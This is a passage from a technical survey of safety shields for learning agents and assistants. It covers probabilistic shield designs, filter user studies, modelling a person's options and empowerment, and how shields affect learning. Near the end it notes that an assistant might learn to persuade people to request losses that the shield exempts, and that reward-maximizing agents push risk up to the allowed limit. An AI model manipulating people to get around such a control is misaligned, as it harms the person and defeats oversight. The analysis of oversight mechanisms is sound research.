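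The accepted risk $\nu$ doesn't appear in the shield's formula. For any $\delta$ and $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a model in which the shield permits a single action that puts the agent over the limit, and another in which it blocks an action although no policy could exceed the limit.

Unnecessary blocking is common in practice. If some policy avoids all risk from the current state, then $V_{\min}(s) = 0$. Any multiple of this is also zero, so the shield permits no risk, however small $\delta$ is. Such a policy existed in all of the paper's test models, and the δ-shield behaved exactly like the classical shield in them. Heck and colleagues therefore also tested an additive version, which limits the absolute increase in risk. In many of the models, it acted either like the classical shield or like no shield at all.

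### Assuming the best or the worst

A better shield keeps a running total, but it still has to make an assumption about the branches that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield assumes the agent would have made the safest choices there, and their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous ones.

The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk, which is how much the agent's choices have raised the lowest achievable risk:

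$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $d_k$ is the agent's choice there (which may be random), and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability that the run reaches that point in the way it did. The shield lets a choice through while the total is at most $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The pessimistic shield uses the highest possible risks, $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$, and adds up how much the agent has lowered them:

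$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k, d_k)\big).$$

It lets a choice through only once this total is at least $V_{\max}(s_0) - \nu$.

Suppose the agent with two decisions tosses a coin over whether to take the first extra risk, and the accepted risk is again 0.2. The two shields disagree:

| | Optimistic shield | Pessimistic shield |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at the start | at least 0.1 | at most 0.271 |
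| Risk after the coin toss | at least 0.145 | at most 0.2305 |
| Incurred risk or safety | 0.045 | 0.0405 |
| Condition | at most 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | at least 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 |
| Decision | allows | blocks |

Both decisions make sense. If the agent is careful from now on, its total risk will be 0.145, which is within the limit. If it takes the next extra risk whenever it can, the total will be 0.2305.

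The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy alone, but its safety guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that the agent's behaviour in the current run is compatible with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but its limit on interference is weaker. It changes a choice only if the agent's behaviour so far is compatible with some unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues compare the optimistic shield to treating the agent as innocent until proven guilty, and the pessimistic shield to the reverse.

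In the two-letter example, the optimistic shield's weak guarantee gives no protection. Accepting the landlord's offer carries a risk of 0.5, the probability that the landlord writes, and the shield allows exactly that much. The same holds for the bank's offer. The shield therefore permits an assistant that accepts everything, and the person falls below the floor for certain. A stricter limit doesn't necessarily help. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely kinds of letter and the accepted risk is 1%. Accepting any one kind of offer carries a risk of exactly 1%, so the shield would permit a ruinous answer to all hundred. This is a serious flaw because most situations an assistant encounters were individually unlikely.

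The pessimistic shield blocks acceptance of both offers. It is reliable, but in the paper's experiments it permitted the same actions as the classical shield, so accepting some risk did not allow the agent any additional actions.

### Deciding in advance where the risk goes

A saturated shield makes every policy safe and can't leave any further policy alone without losing that guarantee. For the letters, one such shield lets the assistant accept the landlord's offer but never the bank's, and another does the opposite. A shield can also split the risk by letting the assistant accept the landlord's offer with probability up to $p$ and the bank's with probability up to $1-p$. The total risk is then at most

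$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5.$$

This gives infinitely many saturated shields, none of them more permissive than another. In the classical case, the union of all correct shields is the best correct shield, but Heck and colleagues prove that the union of all saturated shields is the optimistic shield, which isn't safe.

Someone therefore has to decide which risks the assistant may take, and the mathematics doesn't say whether the flat or the bank account matters more. Nor does the general proof that saturated shields exist show how to find one. Heck and colleagues approach one step by step, using a log of situations and the choices an agent made in them:

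1. Start with the classical shield.
2. Take the next choice in the log and provisionally permit it in the situation where it occurred.
3. Calculate the highest risk among all policies that the shield would now leave alone.
4. Keep the new permission if this risk is at most $\nu$, and withdraw it otherwise. Then return to step 2.

The shield is safe after every round, but what it permits depends on the order of the log. If the landlord's letter comes first, the shield permits the assistant to give up the flat, which uses the whole allowance, and it will never permit closing the account. Heck and colleagues warn that less useful choices can crowd out better ones, and suggest filtering the early entries with another shield. For an assistant, it would make sense to sort the log by how much each action would help the person, so that the shield accepts risk for the most helpful actions first.

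An offline shield is built from a log recorded before the assistant starts, while an online shield starts without a log and learns from episodes (complete runs). The online shield blocks a risky choice the first time the assistant proposes it, then permits it from the next episode on if enough of the risk allowance is left.

The shield waits until the next episode to update because updating at every step would break the guarantee. Suppose the landlord writes and the assistant wants to accept. The shield calculates that permitting this would bring the highest risk to 0.5, so it adds the permission and lets the action through. If the bank had written instead, the shield would have started from the same point and allowed that offer by the same reasoning. An assistant that accepts everything would therefore be allowed to accept either offer. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but chance decides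 which one is in force. If the shield updates only between episodes, its permissions are set before the letter arrives, so the risks from both letters count against the same allowance.

### What the constructed shields achieved

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks: a corridor of 15 cells with slippery floors and a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The agents were greedy, timid or random. The table gives some results for the greedy agents, which pursued their reward without regard for safety. Each entry shows the share of actions the shield permitted, followed by the resulting probability of a breach.

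| Task and accepted risk | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 2%, 0 | 2%, 0 | 20%, 0.100 | 20%, 0.100 |
| Corridor, 0.2 | 0.125 | 2%, 0 | 74%, 0.125 | 94%, 0.125 | 97%, 0.125 |
| Battery, 0.05 | 0.479 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 84%, 0.047 | 85%, 0.050 |
| Smaller drone task, 0.2 | 0.240 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 54%, 0.160 | 66%, 0.200 |
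| Larger drone task, 0.2 | 0.912 | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.139 | 73%, 0.197 | 74%, 0.200 |

In the corridor with an accepted risk of 0.1, the classical shield permitted only 2% of the agent's actions and the online shield permitted 20%. The additive δ-shield exceeded the risk limit by a wide margin in the battery task and by less in the smaller drone task. In the larger drone task it kept within the limit, though its design did not guarantee this, and permitted more actions than the constructed shields did. In most tests, the constructed shields permitted the most actions of the shields that kept within the limit.

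The agent in the corridor gained its extra freedom by raising its chance of falling into the pit from zero to 10%, the most it was allowed. A permissive shield lets an agent take risks up to the accepted limit, and an agent that maximizes only its reward will tend to reach that limit, even if the designer thinks of it as a margin for rare accidents.

Permissiveness also depended on whether the shield took past events into account. A version of the offline shield that considers only the current state permitted 2% of actions in the corridor at 0.1, no more than the classical shield. This version can't treat an agent that has already taken a risk differently from one that hasn't. But it is smaller and generalizes faster from limited data, and in some of the battery tests it permitted more than the full version.

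Computing time was manageable at this scale. The online shield answered about 700 queries a second even in the slowest case. Most offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. However, the largest model had only about 87,000 states, and episodes lasted only 50 steps. Longer episodes slow the online shield down.

### Interference with the person

Permissiveness measures how much freedom a shield leaves the assistant, which can differ greatly from how much the shield affects the person. A shield might block the assistant from making a thousand pointless rearrangements of someone's files, without the person noticing, and also block it from calling them a taxi to the hospital. If every blocked action counts equally, the file blocks are a thousand times as much interference as the taxi block, even though the taxi matters far more to the person.

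When a shield blocks useful help, the person may lose options they would otherwise have gained. Suppose someone has eight options and the shield's floor is four. The assistant could move them to a new service that will give them sixteen options with probability 0.99 but leave them with one if the move fails. A classical shield blocks the move, and the person stays at eight options, or 3 bits. With the move they would have had 3.96 bits on average, almost one bit more. The floor doesn't measure this loss because their options never fell. If the accepted risk is 1%, a constructed shield can permit the move, though that may leave no accepted risk for any other action.

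Blocking help also harms some people more than others. Many people could arrange the move themselves, at the same risk and with no shield to stop them. For someone who depends on the assistant, blocking its help has much the same effect as forbidding the move. The person boxed in by heavy blocks in Du and colleagues' grid is an extreme case, since a shield that stopped the robot from touching the blocks would leave the person trapped.

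A different kind of filter directly changes the person's own actions. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two such filters on 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator. Everyone drove unassisted for five minutes before and after a ten-minute session in which 29 people had a conventional last-resort filter, 29 had a new human-centred filter and 25 had none. Participants knew only that they might get help from an AI system in the ten-minute session.

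The last-resort filter does nothing until the car is about to enter a state from which it can no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting the other car. Then it takes over completely and ignores the driver's input. The human-centred filter also considers how quickly the car is approaching that point. It chooses the steering, throttle and brake settings closest to the driver's own that satisfy

$$Q(x,u) \geq \gamma\, V(x).$$

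Here $V(x)$ is the safety margin that the best possible driving could maintain from the current state $x$, and $Q(x,u)$ is the margin still achievable after the control input $u$. The study used $\gamma = 0.7$, so each control step could use up at most 30% of the margin.

The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3% of driving time compared with 19.7%, but it made smaller changes. The applied input differed from the driver's by an average of 0.184, compared with 0.305 for the last-resort filter. Drivers with the human-centred filter felt significantly more in control than those with the last-resort filter, found the driving smoother and were more satisfied. They also left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

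Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter doesn't compromise agency compared with having no filter. That conclusion is less certain than the comparison between the two filters. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control, and although the difference wasn't statistically significant, a study with 25 to 29 people per group could easily miss a moderate effect. Average lap times in both filter groups also rose when the filter was switched off for the last session, while the unassisted group kept improving. This might suggest over-reliance on the filters, but the difference was not significant either.

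The last-resort filter comes closest to minimal interference as shield designers define it, because it doesn't intervene until the last possible moment. Drivers nevertheless preferred gentler, more frequent corrections. The size and timing of corrections seem to matter to people at least as much as their frequency, which supports Bloem and colleagues' requirement that corrections be small.

It is unclear how far this applies to assistants, because a shield on an assistant never touches the person's own controls. Still, a person could have a similar experience if an assistant spent weeks preparing the sale of their house and the shield then blocked the final signature. Warning them earlier would interfere more often but might do the person less harm. Small corrections are also possible for some office work. For example, a shield could archive a file that the assistant wanted to delete, which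 clears the folder but keeps the file recoverable.

### When a loss can't be undone

The experiments with drones and corridors start afresh after every crash, but someone who loses their home doesn't get a new episode. This changes what the accepted risk means. If each day counts as an episode with an accepted risk of 1%, and the assistant uses the full allowance every day, the chance of a permanent loss within a year is

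$$1 - 0.99^{365} \approx 0.97.$$

For permanent losses, the limit should therefore cover the whole time the assistant works for the person. But that would make the whole period a single episode. An online shield updates only between episodes, so it would never learn during that time and would remain a classical shield.

An offline shield avoids this problem because developers can build it beforehand from simulations or from other people's logs. It keeps the total risk within the limit, which neither the δ-shield nor the optimistic shield guarantees, and it can permit more than the pessimistic shield. But it needs a lot of data, because it identifies a situation by its full history and no two people's histories are alike, so it would have to ignore most of the details. Heck and colleagues propose shields that use only the last few steps, but they have not yet tested them.

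An offline shield could still sacrifice a person in a rare situation, such as when the landlord writes. One remedy is to cap the risk of each action in the situation where the assistant takes it, as well as limiting the total risk. Before building the shield, a program would delete every action after which the lowest achievable risk exceeds, say, one in a thousand. It would delete accepting the landlord's offer without asking, however unlikely the letter was. The cap ensures that the assistant never takes an action that makes a permanent loss likely, but the total limit is still needed because many small risks add up.

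A classical shield may still be the best choice for the gravest losses, provided that some course of action avoids the loss entirely and the person can manage without the blocked help. For example, an assistant gives up very little by never ending a lease without asking. The same strictness would be a mistake for someone already in danger, because doing nothing is then also risky. If every available action has some risk, the version of the classical shield that Heck and colleagues use permits only the actions with the lowest risk. It would block an ambulance that gets the patient to hospital an hour sooner if a slower one were safer by one in a billion, assuming anyone could estimate such probabilities.

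## Where the model of a person's options comes from

The examples so far came with ready-made models, and the flat with the trolley needed only a four-row table. A model of a real person's options requires five kinds of information, and no single source is likely to have all of them.

| What the model needs | Who could supply it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which states to distinguish | A designer, after talking to the person | A phone with a flat battery counts as a working phone |
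| What the person can do in each state | The person or a carer | Stairs count as a way out for someone who can't climb them |
| How the person behaves | Past records or a psychological model | An exit counts although the person would never find it |
| How the world responds | An engineer, a simulator or logged data | A bus that no longer runs still counts |
| Which goals count | The person, or a public list of basic needs | Nobody lists "visit my sister", so the assistant may rule it out |

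All five mistakes make the shield too lenient. The opposite mistakes, such as leaving out a working lift, are also possible, but people would probably notice them sooner because the shield would block harmless actions.

### Written, generated and learned models

Traditionally, an engineer hand-writes the model of how the world responds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* names this work and a lack of convenient software as the two main reasons few researchers use shields. The engineer has to decide which features to keep and describe in a formal language what each action can lead to. The shield also needs a translation function, which turns each observation into a state of the model. If a sensor measures a door opening of 70 centimetres, the function has to classify the door as open or closed, and the right answer may differ for someone in a wheelchair.

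The toolkit in the same paper generates the model automatically for MiniGridSafe, a collection of simulated grids with slippery floors and other moving actors. It gets from a simulator to a working shield in three steps:

1. The program translates the definition of the grid into PRISM, a language for models with probabilities. The result is readable text, with a named formula for each region and a command for each move that includes the chances of slipping. Since the model comes directly from the simulator, the two match and the user doesn't have to write a translation function.
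2. The user states what must not happen and how much risk is acceptable. For every state and action, the program calculates the lowest probability of a breach that is still achievable, and stores the results.
3. A wrapper around the simulator looks up the current state at each step and gives the agent the permitted actions.

In one test, agents had to cross slippery ground next to lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents rarely fell in during training. Unshielded agents also learned to reach the goal, but kept falling in.

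The toolkit lists every state individually, so it only works for small models. A designer who wanted to protect a person's options would also have to label each state with the number of options the person has there. The larger obstacle is that no simulator of a person's daily life is nearly as exact as a simulator of a grid.

Without a simulator, a program can try to infer the model from records. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) did this while agents learned to cross 24 slippery grids with pits. After every 1,000 episodes, a program kept only the type of ground and the position of any neighbouring pits from the recorded runs. It arranged the runs in a tree that branched where runs diverged, then merged branching points if what followed them did not differ statistically. The frequencies in the merged tree became the model's probabilities, and a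 shield computed from this model applied for the next 1,000 episodes.

The shield sped up learning in only some of the grids. In one medium-sized grid with a zigzag route, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest zigzag grids, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. The shield made no difference in the smallest zigzag grids and hardly any in a second type of grid, possibly because the pits there were farther from the best routes.

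A learned model also lacks information about actions the agent has never tried. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that these actions are harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. For the final shield, they propose treating untried actions as unsafe. An assistant that works for a real person would need to treat them as unsafe from the start, because one of them might be ending the person's lease.

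Another weakness of logs, when the model is about options, is that they record what people did, which is often much less than what they could have done. If nobody tried the study door, the log can't show whether it was locked.

Logs are more useful for estimating probabilities once someone has listed what can happen. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) describe a program that starts with a complete map of possible transitions. It estimates their probabilities from counts as the agent learns, and can attach a margin of error to each. For a block of flats, a carer could draw the map of doors, stairs and lifts, and the logs could show how often the lift is out of order.

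### Four models of the person

The shield's model needs assumptions about how the person behaves to work out how many options the person has in a given state. It also needs them to predict what happens next, because people can lose options through their own actions. The designer could treat the person as an adversary who always does whatever is worst, or assume that the person acts at random, behaves as past records predict, or pursues one of several possible goals.

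The choice of model matters even in a small invented example. A front door locks itself when it closes, and the assistant can't open it from outside. While tidying up, the assistant can hang the only key on its hook, put it in the person's coat or put it in a kitchen drawer. A person who looks in the right place overlooks the key 3% of the time, and a person who doesn't find it goes out anyway. The floor is three reachable rooms, and a person who is locked out can't reach any. The shield allows a 5% risk of falling below the floor.

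| Model of the person | What they do before going out | Risk with key on hook | In coat | In drawer | Shield permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Look nowhere | 100% | 100% | 100% | nothing |
| Random | Look in one of the three places or nowhere, with equal odds | 76% | 76% | 76% | nothing |
| Predicted from a log | Look on the hook | 3% | 100% | 100% | hook |
| Wants to catch a bus | Look on the hook and in the coat | 3% | 3% | 100% | hook, coat |
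| Wants to be home for dinner | Look everywhere | 3% | 3% | 3% | all three |

An adversarial person can breach almost any floor, because people can nearly always throw away their own options, for example by dropping their phone in a river or walking out without the key. If the assistant can neither prevent nor undo this, every state can lead to a breach, and the backward algorithm removes them all. The only way left to keep the floor is to restrain the person. If the assistant could bolt the door from the inside, the person would still have every room in the flat, which would be enough to meet the floor. The shield would therefore permit only bolting the door.

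Existing tools can make this assumption by default. In another MiniGridSafe test, an adversary patrolled a fixed route, but the generated model treated it as a player that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. The shielded agent still soon learned to reach its goal without being caught. However, it could stay away from its adversary, which an assistant can't do with the person it serves.

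Assuming that the person acts at random seems neutral and requires no data. Yang and colleagues use random movement to estimate empowerment in their grids. Under this assumption, however, all three places for the key are equally bad. When every action exceeds the accepted risk, the toolkit's shields permit the least risky ones. Here all three are tied, so the shield would let the assistant hide the key in the drawer.

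Prediction from records works as long as the assistant changes nothing. Suppose the key was on the hook on all hundred mornings in the log. The person never had a reason to look elsewhere, so the log doesn't show what they would do if the hook were empty. The table predicts that they would leave without the key. Another prediction method, trained on the same log, might predict that they would search the whole flat, and the shield would then let the assistant move the key to the drawer. People also adapt to an assistant over time, which Yang and colleagues deliberately leave out of their simulations.

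Heitzig and Potham take a model of how people behave given their goals as an input to their theory, and suggest a simple one. With probability $w$ the person acts out of habit, and otherwise they choose imperfectly among the available actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s,g) = w\,\pi^0(a \mid s,g) + (1-w)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,g,b)}}.$$

Here $\pi^0$ is the habit, $Q(s,g,a)$ is how well the person expects action $a$ to serve goal $g$, and a higher $\beta$ again means fewer mistakes.

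The value of $\beta$ can determine what the shield blocks. Suppose a building has two exits, one that works with probability 0.9 and one that works with probability 0.1, and the person knows this and has no habits. With $\beta = 5$ they choose the better exit 98% of the time and get out with probability 0.89. With $\beta = 1$ they choose it 69% of the time and get out with probability 0.65. If the rule requires a probability of at least 0.8, the shield lets the assistant take the person into the building when $\beta = 5$ but not when $\beta = 1$. Heitzig and Potham suggest that $\beta$ could vary from state to state and that observations could help estimate it.

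In the 2025 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham tested a model of this kind on a small grid. A program learned how a simulated person would pursue each possible goal, then trained a robot to increase that person's power. In all five runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way. But some of the model's assumptions are there to influence the robot. For example, Heitzig and Potham write that they made the simulated person distrust the robot to encourage commitments, not to be realistic. A shield needs an accurate model, so it can't simply adopt this one.

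The designer also has to decide how to combine the goals. In the key example, if the risk must be acceptable for each goal, the shield permits only the hook and the coat. Averaging the risk across goals is more lenient. If the person has to catch a bus on only 2% of mornings, the drawer's average risk is just under 5%, so the shield permits it, even though a person in a hurry would certainly be locked out.

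The most practical approach is probably to count options using a goal-conditioned model of the person, and to predict events using a limited range of plausible behaviour. That range should include ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a key, but not deliberate acts, such as throwing the key away, because those are the person's own choice.

### Estimating options when there are too many to count

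In a small model, a program can calculate empowerment exactly with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of the person's actions until they carry as much information as possible. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as the action sequences get longer. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 3.7 quadrillion sequences of 20 steps.

A program can avoid the full calculation by simulating a sample of possible futures and counting the different outcomes, as Du and colleagues did in their grid with heavy blocks. But if positions can vary continuously, almost every simulated future ends somewhere slightly different, so the count is not very informative. For their study with real users, Du and colleagues therefore replaced empowerment with the variance of the final positions in ten simulated futures.

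Variance is quick to calculate but can be badly misleading, because it can rise when a person loses options. If eleven shops are evenly spaced along a street at positions 0 to 10, and the simulated person is equally likely to end up at each, the variance is 10. If the nine shops in the middle close and the person is equally likely to end up at either remaining shop, it rises to 25. Random drift also raises the variance, even though the person doesn't choose it. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes this noise is small and equally strong everywhere. In the grid, the substitute usually worked, but the robot needed more steps to free the person. In one test, the robot succeeded in only 99% of trials because it sometimes blocked the goal.

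The user study used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant shared the controls but couldn't see the flags, and had only the player's last 20 inputs to go by. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 practised for 25 rounds and then played 50 rounds with each of two assistants, one of which earned an extra reward for variance. The order of the assistants varied between players to separate their effects from the effect of practice, and nobody knew how the assistants differed. Both assistants had already trained for 500 rounds with a simulated pilot and kept learning during the study.

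Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the variance reward and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. With the reward, they also agreed more strongly that the assistant made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They gave higher ratings for control too, but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions.

The benefit depended on the kind of mistakes the pilot made. In tests with simulated pilots, the variance reward raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.7% for a pilot that took a wrong action 30% of the time. It did not help a pilot that often repeated its previous action. That pilot's success rate was 37.3% with the reward and 38.4% without it.

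The study provides good evidence that a crude estimate can improve an assistant's training, but it doesn't show that the estimate is accurate enough for a floor. The assistant helped mainly by slowing and steadying the spacecraft. When Du and colleagues gave variance too much weight, the assistant tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can still move in many directions, so an assistant might satisfy a floor on variance without ever letting the player land.

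Contrastive learning has since offered a closer approximation. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used it in 2024 to estimate empowerment from learned representations of states. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) describes a recent version, designed for artificial agents. A program trains two classifiers to distinguish future states that really followed from ones it has taken from other records. One classifier receives the current state and the action, and the other receives only the current state. The difference between their outputs estimates

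$$\log \frac{p(s^+ \mid s,a)}{p(s^+ \mid s)},$$

which is positive if the action made the future state $s^+$ more likely. The average of this quantity is the information that the action carries about the future. After 500,000 training steps, the program freezes both classifiers and trains a small network to predict the average from the current state alone. That network can then score any state quickly, which would suit a shield.

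Other recent work estimates empowerment from text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) does this for AI agents, using records of their interactions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) is closer to what a shield needs because it uses a pre-trained language model in place of the person. It trains an assistant to write only text that this model can easily predict and to leave the rest to the person. The reasoning is that a choice can't carry more information than its uncertainty, so a person loses little influence when the assistant makes a predictable choice for them.

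The method estimates that uncertainty from a single sample, which can be far too low. Suppose a person writes the expected word 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of a thousand others with equal odds. The true uncertainty is 1.47 bits, but a single sample gives an estimate of 0.15 bits nine times out of ten. The estimate usually misses the occasional surprising word, which matters most here.

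### Which estimates a floor can rely on

An estimate that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low can still be useful in training, where the errors may average out. But enforcing a floor on the number of options a person has requires an estimate that the true number is very unlikely to fall below.

| Estimate | Known error | Suitable for a floor? |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes counted in simulated runs | Treats chance as choice, so it can be too high unless nothing is random | Only in a world without chance |
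| Information calculated from a few runs | Tends to be too high | No |
| Variance of final positions | Can be wrong in either direction | No |
| Variational approximation, a method from 2015 | A lower bound in theory, but sampling adds error | Only with an added margin |
| Contrastive learning | Correct once training has converged, with no stated margin before that | Not yet |
| Uncertainty from one sample of text | A noisy estimate of an upper bound | No |
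| Share of simulated runs that attain a goal | Has a margin that depends on the number of runs | Yes |

Information estimates tend to be too high, and an example with two buttons shows why. Each button produces one of the same two outcomes at random with equal probability, so the person has no control and the true value is zero. If a program presses each button once, the outcomes differ half the time, and the buttons then appear to give the person one bit of control. The average estimate is therefore half a bit.

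Counting different outcomes is no safer when chance is involved, because the dead buttons lead to two outcomes and so seem to offer a choice. Without chance, the count can't be too high if the simulation is right, but it misses options that require planning. If a place is ten correct turns away, with four choices at each turn, a simulated person who moves at random gets there about once in a million runs. A floor then becomes stricter than necessary, while a budget for losses becomes too lenient, because the assistant could destroy an option that the program never counted.

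Goal-based power seems the most promising measure for a shield because it is calculated from probabilities, which standard statistical methods can bound. Brorholt and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate margins of error from transition counts. Nobody appears to have applied the inequality to a person's options in a shield, but the calculation is simple. If a simulated person attains a goal in 95% of 1,000 independent runs, a cautious estimate of the true probability is 0.89, because a lower probability would produce a result this high less than 0.1% of the time. With eight such goals, $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, the power is 2.85 bits using 0.95 and 2.66 bits using 0.89. A shield with a floor of 2.75 bits should therefore block an action that leads to this state, even though the first estimate is above the floor.

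The number of runs needed for each value grows slowly with the size of the model. With 10,000 states and eight goals, about 2,600 runs per goal and state keep the chance of any excessive value below 0.1%. The total is still roughly 200 million runs, and all of them would have to be repeated if the model changed.

The shield needs similar margins for its predictions of what happens next. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields built from single best estimates can violate the safety rule, and that existing shields with learned models generally have no guarantee when data is limited. Heck and colleagues note that learned models could support provable safety if their accuracy were formally guaranteed.

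Such guarantees are much harder to obtain for a person's behaviour than for a slippery floor. Hoeffding's inequality covers only random variation in the simulated runs. If the simulated person always searches the kitchen drawer and the real one never does, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't correct it. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, especially through "wishful thinking" in the model of human behaviour. An assistant whose work becomes easier when people appear more capable should therefore have no part in training that model.

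## How shielding and learning affect each other

An assistant that learns while in use adjusts its behaviour to the consequences of its actions, and a shield changes those consequences. Shielding often speeds up learning, but the assistant may never learn to protect a person's options without the shield.

### What the learner experiences

Under a pre-shield, the learner has fewer actions to choose from. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the result as a new MDP without the unsafe actions. The learner gets no information about the missing actions, not even that they are harmful.

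Under a post-shield, the learner can propose any action. If the shield replaces the proposal, the learner observes the replacement action and its reward, and updates its estimate for that action as usual. How it should update its estimate for the rejected proposal is less obvious. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either punishing the proposal with a negative reward or crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned.

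Suppose an assistant earns one point for clearing a folder, whether it archives the files or deletes them, and nothing for leaving them. Some files are the person's only copies, so the shield blocks deletion and archives the files instead. The table shows the value the assistant learns to assign to each action it proposes.

| Treatment of deletion | Delete | Archive | Leave | What the learner does without the shield |
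|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shield | never updated | 1 | 0 | depends on the starting value for deletion |
| Post-shield, proposal credited | 1 | 1 | 0 | deletes or archives |
| Post-shield, proposal punished | −1 | 1 | 0 | archives |

With crediting, the learner may settle on proposing deletion every time. This does no harm while the shield turns every deletion into archiving, but without the shield this policy would destroy the files. Punishment gives the learner a reason to prefer archiving, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, for example in folders the learner rarely encountered. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) adds that an agent that keeps exploring after training may still break the rule. The shield therefore has to stay on after training with either crediting or punishment.

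Learners that use neural networks usually store their experience and train on it, so designers have to decide whether to store the action the learner proposed or the one the shield replaced it with. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's own choices, must store the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from actions chosen in other ways, so they can store the replacement instead and treat the shield as an expert. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that the critic, the part of a learner that estimates how good actions are, learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal.

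The choice of algorithm also affects how a learner responds to being overruled. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some common algorithms ignore changes to their actions, while others learn to avoid changes that lower their reward. An assistant trained with the second kind of algorithm might keep well away from the option floor, which would be good. But if the shield exempts losses that the person has requested, the assistant might also learn to persuade people to request them.

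Submitting a ranked list of proposals instead of a single one also teaches the learner more per step. If the shield blocks every proposal on a list of three and chooses a fourth action, the learner can update its estimates for all four actions, compared with two when it submits a single proposal.

### When learning still converges

Some learning algorithms provably find an optimal policy in any finite MDP if they get enough experience. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield need not spoil this:

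1. Pair each state of the environment with each state of the shield.
2. In any such pair, the shield either lets an action through or replaces it by a fixed rule, which may involve chance. Either way, the pair and the proposed action determine the probabilities of the next pair and the reward.
3. The pairs therefore form an ordinary MDP, and any algorithm that converges in ordinary MDPs converges in this one.

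The argument requires the learner to observe the shield's state. Suppose a rule lets an assistant close a room for at most nine steps while it replaces the lock. The shield permits a pause early in the job but not when time is running out. A learner that observes the lock but not the step counter gets different results from trying to pause in what looks like the same situation. A plain option floor avoids this problem because what the shield permits depends only on the current state of the environment.

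The guarantee that learning will settle also requires the replacement rule and the environment, including the person, to stay the same over time. Suppose someone used to take their key from the hook, but after a month of the assistant handing it to them, they no longer look there. Leaving the key on the hook now has different consequences. The designer can restore the guarantee by adding the person's habit to the state, for instance as the number of days since they last fetched the key themselves. But people also adapt in ways that nobody records, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

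An assistant whose learning never settles may be less useful, but this alone doesn't put the person below the floor. A classical shield works whatever the assistant has learned, provided the shield's abstraction covers how the person behaves after adapting. A shield that accepts some risk is more vulnerable, because if it assumes that the person checks the hook and that habit changes, its risk calculation will be wrong too.

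Updating the shield also creates a new MDP. Brorholt and colleagues recomputed their shield from the learner's data every 1,000 episodes. In three of their five test environments, updates lowered the reward, which recovered as the learner adapted. They write that the agent "effectively experiences a different environment". A shield that permits more after each episode also creates a new MDP each time it changes. If the updates stop, the convergence argument applies again from that point, as long as the learner still explores enough.

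It is unclear how often to update, because more frequent updates went with higher risk in one task and lower risk in another. When a simulated ant had to get around a predator, updating every 250 episodes produced a final policy with a 9.7% chance of an unsafe episode, compared with 3.7% when updating every 1,500. When an agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, updating every 250 episodes produced a policy with no measurable risk but a negative reward, while updating every 2,000 gave a much higher reward and a risk of 8.2%.

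### Learning experiments since 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, though small by today's standards, showed that a shield can help a learner. On a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. On a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid an opponent circling the centre. The shielded robots never broke the rules and tended to learn faster.

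On the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked proposals and received no penalty for blocked ones found the optimal path. Robots that submitted a single proposal or were penalized for blocked ones settled on a worse path. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why. Perhaps the penalties taught the robot to stay away from places where the shield blocked many actions, even though the best path ran through them. If so, an assistant that is penalized for every blocked proposal might avoid whole areas of work where a person's options are at stake, including those where the person most needs help.

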